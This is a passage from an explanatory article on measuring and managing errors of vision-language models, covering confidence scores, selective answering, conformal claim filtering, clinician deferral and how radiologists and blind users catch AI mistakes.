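The reviewers' 200 cases contain the other 60 errors, so the model was wrong on 30% of them. If the system had picked 200 cases at random, the reviewers would have received only about 20 errors, and about 80 would have gone out. With a perfect confidence score, the system would send reviewers all 100 wrong answers and no correct ones.

Selective risk, the error rate among the questions a system answers, doesn't measure the reviewers' workload. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers only 100 and gets five of those wrong, its selective risk is 5%, but reviewers receive the other 900. Its errors amount to 0.5% of all questions asked, mostly because reviewers handle 90% of them.

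### Calibration and ranking

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of being right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers often sort answers into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. If 400 answers have an average confidence of 90% but only 70% are right, and the other 600 are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

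A well-calibrated confidence score may still be no help in choosing which answers to review. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 90%, its calibration error would be zero, but the score could not separate the 100 wrong answers from the rest. A score can also be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. If right answers all score 60% and wrong ones 50%, a threshold of 55% separates them perfectly.

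### Sources of a confidence score

| Source | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model rates its own answer, for example from 0 to 100 | Text interface |
| Agreement among samples | The model answers several times, and the score is the share that match the most common answer | Text interface and several times the computing |
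| Internal probe | A small classifier predicts from internal values whether the answer is right | A copy of the model and labelled answers |
| Trained selector | A separate component predicts whether the answer is right | Labelled answers; some designs also need internal values |

For an answer with token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the average is usually geometric:

$$s = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

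Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6, the square root of their product. Without the root, long answers would score lower simply for being long.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of such scores on questions about images. The most accurate model tested got 70% of the questions right. When the score was the probability of the model's answer, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions while keeping selective risk at 1%. Recalibrating the probabilities raised this to 12.4%, and a selector trained on the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer raised it to 15.7%. A perfect selector would have let the model answer 65.7%.

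The selector helped less when the risk limit was looser, raising coverage only from 54.0% to 55.8% at 10% risk. Selectors that used only the question or only the image reached at most 0.02% coverage at 1% risk, which suggests that a selector has to assess how well the answer fits both.

### Token probability after reasoning

Token probabilities become less useful when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They measured how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The self-check score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. They calculated the agreement score from ten sampled answers.

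| | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog) | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

This is probably because the model reaches an answer in its reasoning before it gives its final answer. If it has already written "so the nail is 3 inches long", then "3" is almost certain to follow, even if the nail is 2 inches long. The token probability then shows that the answer matches the reasoning, even though the model may have misread the picture.

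To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the answer appeared in the reasoning, masked every mention of it, and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for models that reason, and the first three rows of the table support this, but the last row, on naming breeds, does not. Naming a breed depends mainly on recognising what the picture shows, and agreement's score fell by half on that task. In a version of the model trained to reason, agreement scored slightly lower still on breeds, at 0.22, while the self-check scored 0.54. Repeated samples can expose a slip in arithmetic because the model reasons afresh for each one, but they all start from the same visual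 tokens, so a recognition error may recur across them. A developer whose task is mostly recognition should therefore test agreement on that task before committing to ten answers per question.

### Agreement and probes on text in images

Misreading a "50 mph" sign as "60 mph" changes one character and may matter a great deal. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested several scores on questions about text in images and videos. They measured agreement character by character, because two answers can be close in meaning and still differ in the digit that counts. The table shows the average share of right decisions on four benchmarks, where a right decision means giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one:

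| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five samples | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Trained judge model | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Internal probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The instruction did badly because the models rarely followed it. When they did decline, their answers would nearly always have been wrong.

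The probes were small classifiers, one for each layer, and the five best decided by vote. They performed best when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, but they often failed on others. Probes trained for Qwen on a set of charts, maps and web pages made the right decision only 53.7% of the time on the other three benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for agreement. Across the two models and four training sets, agreement was the best or joint best method on unfamiliar benchmarks in six of eight comparisons. In both exceptions, the probes had been trained on the most comprehensive of the four benchmarks, so buyers have reason to ask what a probe was trained on.

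Asking the model the same thing in another form is a version of the agreement test that needs less computation. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had named was in the image. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and separate object detectors tended not to find those objects either. Software could refer captions with such contradictions to a person, but it would miss invented objects that the model then confirmed.

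### A selector that inspects the evidence

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, give the selector something to inspect. The answering model must crop the part of the image that supports its answer. A second model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, then reads the question, image, crops, reasoning and answer, and predicts three things:

1. **Correctness:** whether the answer is right.
2. **Localisation:** whether the crops contain the relevant region. In training, this counted as true if they covered at least 75% of the marked region on average.
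3. **Coherence:** whether the crops support the answer. Another VLM supplied these training labels, and people agreed with 92% of a sample of 200.

The final score is a weighted sum of three scores, with a weight of 0.6 for correctness and weights of 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two. Suppose the model says that the dog's collar is blue, and the selector gives the answer 0.9 for correctness. If the crop shows only grass, the other two scores might be 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.61. An answer with a crop that shows the collar might get 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for each of the other two, for a total of 0.84.

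The selector needs no access to the answering model's internals, so it also works with closed models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained it on answers from a small open model and tested it on o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest models from their developers. The table compares its coverage with that of the same selector trained only to predict correctness:

| Benchmark and risk limit | o3: correctness only | o3: SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro: correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro: SIEVES |
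|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details), 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images), 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images), 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models), 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| VizWiz (blind people's photographs), 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

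The differences at these risk limits are larger than average. Across seven limits from 1% to 30% and all five benchmarks, SIEVES raised average coverage from 35% to 41% for o3 and from 50% to 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 95.0% on V* Bench is also less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.3% of those questions correctly, so its error rate was already close to the 5% limit without a selector.

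Results are poor on VizWiz, the dataset closest to everyday use. Even when allowed to get one answer in five wrong, the system could answer only about one question in ten. Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that the system answers too few questions under strict error limits to allow full automation.

The SIEVES paper also compares its selector with agreement among five answers. Five answers cost $9.83 per 100 questions, while one answer and the selector cost $1.85. Agreement did better on V* Bench, with 59.4% coverage against the selector's 42.6%, averaged over the models tested. On the other three benchmarks, its coverage was 0% at the reported risk limits. Five samples give only a few possible scores, so many answers tie, and unanimous answers get the highest score. If more than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold can bring the risk down to 1%. Weighting the five answers by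 their SIEVES scores broke these ties and gave the best coverage on all four benchmarks.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A developer can also try to make the model itself decline more often, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from declining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading helps hallucination persist, because developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores.

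The model from the first example scores 90% if it answers all 1,000 questions, but only 76% if it declines the 200 doubtful ones, even though declining them reduces its errors from 100 to 40.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and declining earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

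To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the developer sets this threshold equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, 75% requires 3, 90% requires 9 and 99% requires 99. With a penalty of 9, a model that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 900 right scores 900 − 900 = 0. If it declines 200 questions and gets 760 of the other 800 right, it scores 760 − 360 = 400. With a penalty of 1, it scores 800 by answering everything and 720 by declining the 200. It would have got 70% of those 200 questions right, so declining them raises the score only when the threshold is above 70%.

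Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the question's instructions, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. Whitehead and colleagues had already used such penalties to score answers to image questions in 2022. With their best selector, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the share of questions answered from 79.1% to 11.4% and the selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) from 18.2% to 0.6%.

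Partial credit for declining also works, but the amount matters. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in an image, gives 0.25 points for declining and none for a wrong answer. If a confident right answer earns a full point, a model scores better on average by guessing whenever it is more than 25% sure. This discourages wild guesses, but 25% is far too low a threshold for reading X-rays.

### Removing claims until the error target is met

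A threshold on the whole answer wastes a long description that has one doubtful claim. Conformal methods remove the doubtful claims instead, and set the threshold so that the result meets a stated error target. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) traces the approach to work by Mohri and Hashimoto on text models in 2024. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted it to images as ConfLVLM:

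1. The developer collects *n* images with descriptions, splits each description into claims, and labels every claim as right or wrong.
2. A scoring rule gives each claim a confidence. It might use the claim's probability under the model, or CLIP's score for how well the claim matches the image.
3. For each description, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes enough wrong claims.
4. It sorts these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and takes number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures the developer will accept.
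5. For every new image, it removes all claims that do not score above this threshold.

Suppose the claims about the dog photograph score 0.95 for the dog, 0.90 for the grass, 0.70 for the blue collar, 0.60 for a ball that isn't there and 0.50 for the bench. The lowest threshold that removes the ball is 0.60. With 99 such descriptions and α = 0.1, the program uses the 90th lowest of their thresholds, which might be 0.75. A new description with the same scores would keep the dog and the grass but lose the collar and the bench, which are both correct, along with the ball.

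If *L* is the amount of error left in the filtered description and λ is the amount the developer tolerates, the guarantee is

$$P(L \le \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With λ = 0 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered descriptions should contain no wrong claim. In ConfLVLM's experiments, an invented object counted as 3 and any other error as 1, so λ = 1 would allow one wrong colour but no invented objects.

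The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the new case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the 90th-lowest calibration threshold is high enough at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's own confidence is inaccurate. A poor scoring rule only causes the method to remove more correct claims.

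ConfLVLM met its targets in tests on 500 COCO photographs, split at random into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. Filtering reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an error from 87.8% to 10.0%. In the paper's abstract, these figures are error rates for claims, but in its results section, 87.8% is a share of responses. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the guarantee covers only errors that GPT-4o would detect.

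### What the guarantee leaves out

An empty description contains no errors, so it counts as a success. ConfLVLM removed more claims and returned more empty answers as the error target became stricter. This happens because a description with ten independent claims is free of errors 90% of the time only if each claim is about 99% reliable. Developers should therefore report the share of correct claims that the filter keeps as well as the error target. Unless the software marks removed findings, someone reading a hospital report cannot tell whether the filter removed a finding or there was none.

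A better scoring rule meets the same target while removing fewer claims. For LLaVA-1.5, using CLIP's scores required removing fewer claims than using the model's own probabilities, but CLIP had little or no advantage for the other models. In contrast, *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that its scores, which come entirely from the model, led to fewer empty answers than external checkers did.

The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states for text models. Suppose a hospital has 900 routine X-rays and 100 taken at the bedside, which are often harder to read. If 95% of the routine reports and 45% of the bedside reports are free of errors, then 900 of the 1,000 reports are error-free, which meets a 90% target. But more than half the bedside reports, whose patients are often the sickest,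 would contain an error. Calibrating separately for each group solves this for groups the hospital knows about and has enough labelled cases for.

If the hospital buys a new scanner, the new cases may no longer resemble the calibration cases, and the guarantee then stops holding without warning. Ordinary thresholds have the same problem. Whitehead and colleagues found that their thresholds worked fairly well on new questions of the same kind, but *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) notes that thresholds set for a given risk do not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

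SIEVES shows that a confidence threshold set on one dataset can be far from right for another. Rodriguez and Rohrbach set a threshold on a separate dataset, counting 1 point for each right answer and subtracting 2 for each wrong one, and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on the five benchmarks. On HR-Bench-8k, o3 scored 17.9 points per 100 questions with the threshold, but it would have scored 46 by answering every question, because it got 82.0% of them right. On VizWiz, it scored 6.3 points with the threshold and would have lost about 59 by answering everything. The threshold was much too strict for HR-Bench-8k but valuable for VizWiz, so a hospital needs its own labelled cases to set one.

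### Deferring to a clinician

All these methods ask how likely the model is to be wrong. For a hospital, it also matters whether the clinician would do better on the same case. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, learns this from past cases. For each case it needs the AI's score for disease, the clinician's own reading and the true outcome. It then estimates, for each range of scores, whether the AI or the clinician is more reliable. Here is an invented example:

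| AI's score for disease | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 68% | 88% | Clinician |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 85% | 84% | AI |
| 0.9 to 1 | 96% | 93% | AI |

A simple confidence threshold of 90% would also have sent the third row to the clinician, who does no better there.

On past breast-screening cases, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it compares the system with the people it would work beside. But the AI systems in that study each gave one score for one disease. A VLM's report contains many claims, so the same approach would need a score, clinicians' readings and known outcomes for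 each kind of finding.

RadFlag, a 2024 method for checking AI-written X-ray reports, needs only the model's text interface and a temperature setting. It samples several reports for the same X-ray, and a language model counts how many of them support each claim in the original. If the original mentions a breathing tube but only two of ten samples do, RadFlag flags that sentence for review or removal. Its developers report that the flags are usually right. The method cannot flag a tube that appears in all ten samples, even if the X-ray shows no tube.

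More recent work suggests that trained scorers work better, though it tested them on other kinds of image. Rodriguez and Rohrbach note that recent medical systems ask a general language model with no special training whether the evidence supports a claim. In their tests, these untrained scorers usually did much worse than trained ones.

### Confident errors that nobody reviews

Suppose a model mistakes a nipple shadow on a chest X-ray for a lung nodule. The shadow resembles a nodule in the visual tokens, so the model assigns "nodule" a high probability, its stated confidence is high, and all ten sampled answers report a nodule. Every confidence score is high, so the report goes out without review. Huang makes the general point that agreement among samples from one model does not add independent evidence.

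Raising the threshold does not catch errors that have the highest possible score. Suppose that, of the 800 answers in the first example, 525 have that score and 25 of those are wrong. With the threshold at its maximum, the system answers only those 525. Selective risk falls from 5% to 4.8%, while the reviewers' workload rises from 200 cases to 475.

Evidence from text models suggests that these scores are generally weak at catching confident errors. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated published detection methods and found that the methods more readily flagged answers expressing doubt than confident wrong answers. The methods had particular trouble detecting errors that persisted through every rewording. Signals from inside the model were more informative about those errors than anything in its output, so probes are worth trying where the developer has the weights.

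Poor images can cause the same failure, because a confidence threshold protects against them only if confidence falls as the image gets worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that confidence falls too little when a model sees less of a video, so the threshold gives a false sense of security. A developer can test for this by blurring or cropping labelled images and checking whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Missing or wrong images need separate safeguards, such as file checks and training like TIDE's.

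Finding confident errors takes evidence from outside the model, such as a detector that makes different mistakes or a person who checks some of the answers that would otherwise skip review. If reviewers check a random 5% of the 800 answers in each batch, they should find about two errors among those 40. Most of the errors remain, but after ten batches the hospital has checked 400 answers and knows its selective risk to within about two percentage points. Reviewers should not know which cases are part of the audit, since a label such as "high confidence" may affect how carefully they look.

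## How well people catch the errors that remain

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports, 100 of them contain an error, and reviewers miss 30% of those, so 30 faulty reports go out. If a developer then halves the model's error rate, but reviewers now miss 60% of the 50 faulty reports, 30 still go out.

These figures are illustrative, but the rule behind them is general. The reviewer miss rate is the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer lets through. With *N* drafts, an error rate *q* and a miss rate *m*, the number of errors that escape is

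$$\text{escaped errors} = N \times q \times m$$

A fix that lowers the error rate from *q* to *q′* therefore reduces escaped errors only if

$$\frac{m'}{m} < \frac{q}{q'}$$

Halving the error rate helps as long as the miss rate less than doubles.

The miss rate can rise even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as a breathing tube reported on an X-ray without one, and 50 are plausible, such as a skin fold described as the edge of a collapsed lung. Reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 50% of the plausible ones:

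| | Errors in drafts | Errors that go out | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 5 + 25 = 30 | 30% |
| Fix removes the obvious errors | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Fix removes the plausible errors | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Fix removes the obvious errors, and reviewers relax | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The first fix mostly removes errors that reviewers would have caught anyway. If reviewers also check less carefully because they see fewer errors, and miss 60% of the plausible errors, the gain disappears.

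### When errors become rarer

People searching images for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this effect in people who label images. As targets became more common, miss rates fell and false alarms rose. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

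Pooling several people's judgements did not help at that prevalence. If each person misses 60% of targets independently, a majority vote of three misses 65% and a majority vote of seven misses 71%. A hospital that adds a second reviewer would do better to recheck every report that either reviewer flags. Two such reviewers would together miss 36% of targets but raise more false alarms.

The study's participants were labelling images, not checking AI drafts, so its results suggest whether the miss rate will rise or fall as a model improves, but not by how much.

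A reviewer may also have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of not having found it after *V* minutes is $\exp(-V/\kappa)$, where κ is the average time needed to find one. An error costs *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it and *c* minutes if it gets out. Leaving out costs that don't depend on *V*, the worker minimises

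$$V + q\,(c-R)\exp(-V/\kappa)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q\exp(-V/\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error, and the right side does not contain *q*. A better model therefore saves the worker time but lets through just as many errors. With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes), 0.85% of drafts go out wrong:

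| Model's error rate | Checking time per draft | Miss rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 16.9% | 0.85% |

Escaped errors fall only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

The result assumes that reviewers know the error rate and weigh the full consequences of an error, and it is only approximate under other assumptions about how people search. A reviewer who trusts the model too much does worse. If the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer spends less than a minute checking and about 8.5% of drafts go out with errors.

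Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked text briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people or images.

The prevalence effect may also matter when a system uses confidence to choose which answers a person reviews. In the earlier example, 30% of the referred cases were wrong, compared with 5% of the answers that skipped review. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI sorts mammograms by likely risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they report cancer because their list contains more of it. If the same applies to errors in drafts, reviewers will be more alert when checking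 referred cases than when auditing a random sample of the others. An auditor who misses half the errors would find 2.5% wrong when the true rate is 5%. Adding drafts with known errors to the audit, then removing them before release, would measure how many errors the auditor misses.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it in mammography. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

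| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated most mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the study measured the drop in accuracy against readings with correct suggestions, which may have raised accuracy, so the drop may overstate the harm compared with reading without AI. The AI was also simulated, and a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably lose radiologists' trust in ordinary use.

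*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. Some of the marks were false alarms, pointing to normal variations in the blood vessels. Each group of readers gave 30 ratings of these scans under each condition:

| Readers | Rated as unremarkable without AI | Rated as unremarkable with the false mark |
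|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

In this study, the false marks did not affect the most experienced readers on this measure. The study is small, however. A mark on a scan also shows the reader exactly where to look, so an expert can quickly recognise a normal vessel, while a suggested category gives no location to check. This difference could explain why experience protected readers fully in this experiment and only partially in the other, though neither experiment tested that explanation.

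Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. It also describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but misled them on hard cases. The pathology result matters for model fixes because the errors that remain after a fix may well be concentrated in hard cases.

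Reviewers of AI-written text also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. They had no image to check, so these rates may not apply to X-ray reports.

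### Radiologists editing AI drafts

A VLM produces a whole report for the radiologist to edit, rather than a single piece of advice such as a suggested category or a mark. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, using Flamingo-CXR, a version of the early VLM Flamingo trained to write chest X-ray reports. Sixteen radiologists in India took part. The X-rays came from intensive care patients at an American hospital and from patients of a hospital group in India.

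In one test, a clinician edited the model's draft, and two other raters compared the edited report with one that a radiologist had written without AI. At least one rater judged the edited report equal or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones.

This standard is fairly easy to meet. If two raters each had an independent 50% chance of judging the edited report at least as good, at least one would do so in 75% of cases. The edited drafts scored slightly above that level in India and below it in intensive care. A rater's preference also does not show how many of the draft's errors the clinician caught, because the rater may prefer a clearer report that still contains an error.

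The study gives a reason to expect some benefit from radiologists and AI working together. Among reports with errors, the AI's mistakes mostly concerned findings and their location, while the radiologists' mostly concerned findings and their severity. The peer-reviewed version appeared a year later as *Collaboration between clinicians and vision-language models in radiology report generation* (2024). A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, notes that both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

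Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists who used AI drafts in ordinary care at 12 American hospitals. They compared 11,980 X-ray studies reported with a draft against the same number that the same radiologists had reported earlier without one:

| | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
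| Reports later corrected by an addendum | 16 | 17 |

Other radiologists also reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy.

These results are reassuring, but they don't show what share of errors radiologists miss. Addenda record only errors that someone noticed later. The reviewing radiologists agreed only fairly well with one another, and 400 reports with AI and 400 without are too few to detect a small rise in serious errors. The radiologists writing the reports also had to select the template that contained the draft, so they may have used it less often on difficult X-rays.

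The radiologists edited a median of 31% of the words in drafts for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. These figures do not measure how many errors they caught, because a radiologist may rewrite a correct sentence in a preferred style and leave a wrong one unchanged.

Another part of the study shows why a miss rate is hard to measure in routine care. The AI screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that needed urgent attention. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that radiologists had reported, a sensitivity of 72.7%. The radiologists' final reports served as the reference, so the figures would not include a collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Measuring those shared errors requires a separate reference, such as a later CT scan.

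Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, ran a prospective study with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited a draft from the model Janus-Pro-CXR, while another wrote a report without AI. A senior radiologist then revised and approved the reports before clinical use.

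| | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average report quality score | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Standard deviation of the quality score | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average agreement score | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Average time | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds |

Expert raters gave the edited drafts higher scores, and the smaller spread suggests fewer very poor reports. Three or more experts preferred the AI's unedited report to the junior radiologist's in 30.4% of cases, and preferred the edited draft to the junior radiologist's in 54.3%. This suggests that the junior radiologists improved the drafts, though the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from correcting errors and how much from better wording. Experienced radiologists might gain less from editing AI drafts than junior ones.

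### Time saved and errors caught

Several studies report larger time savings. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that the median reporting time for chest X-rays fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

A radiologist can recognise a plainly normal X-ray quickly, so 12 seconds is not necessarily careless, but it leaves little time to look for something the draft has left out. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* timed radiologists on a text-only task, looking for errors in written reports. The fastest radiologist took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193. Such proofreading may take longer than confirming a short draft about a normal chest.

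AI may save radiologists the most time where its omissions are hardest to notice. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole reduction came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI found something, the time stayed about the same (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). If the AI misses a fracture and finds nothing else, the X-ray is in the group that radiologists read faster.

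People can read faster without missing more. In another study in that review, radiologists who used AI drafts took 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray instead of 34.2, and found several abnormalities more often. For example, their sensitivity for a widened outline of the centre of the chest rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model, so an independent repeat would be useful.

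Lijo suggests a way to compare time and errors without putting a fixed price on an error. If a tool saves *t* minutes per task and adds δ escaped errors per task, it breaks even when an escaped error costs

$$\lambda^* = \frac{t}{\delta}$$

The 12-hospital study found that AI drafts saved 29.4 seconds per report. If the drafts also caused one extra error to go out per 1,000 reports, they would save time overall only if such an error took less than 8.2 hours on average to put right. Many wording errors would take less time than that, but a delayed cancer diagnosis probably would not. The peer review of 800 reports could not have detected an increase of one in 1,000, so the study cannot show whether the drafts saved the hospitals time overall.

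### People who cannot check by looking

Blind and low-vision people use VLMs to read medicine labels, choose clothes and understand charts. They often have to judge a description without comparing it with the picture.

People miss many errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an experiment with a prototype that named common foods, such as cans, drinks and bags of crisps. Blind and low-vision participants noticed only half of its mistakes, even after several attempts. The products may have been hard to tell apart by touch because their shapes and sizes were similar. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) found that users had difficulty judging how often a recogniser was wrong and which answers were wrong. Users liked to compare results from several apps.

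Blind users can catch some errors from context. They can recognise that an accordion reported in a kitchen is probably a mistake, but a kettle reported there would raise no suspicion. The language prior tends to add objects that fit the scene, so the errors it causes are hard to catch this way. A fix that removes implausible errors but leaves plausible ones would take away the cue these users depend on.

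Sound can help people catch errors in video descriptions. In *SPICA* (2024), a participant became suspicious when a description mentioned a second person but he could hear only one. He checked descriptions of nearby frames, which mentioned one person, and concluded that the first description was probably wrong. When participants could not resolve an error, they usually skipped the description and relied on the video's original sound.

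Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether disagreement between models could serve as a cue to how reliable a description is. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe every image three times. Another model then split the nine descriptions into separate facts, combined them, and wrote a short summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned. The combined description might state, for example, that a table's top is marble according to five descriptions, glass according to three and wood according to one.

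Fifteen blind and low-vision people each judged nine difficult images. They had one description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to name any claim that seemed unreliable. The table gives total counts over 45 judgements in each column, leaving out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments:

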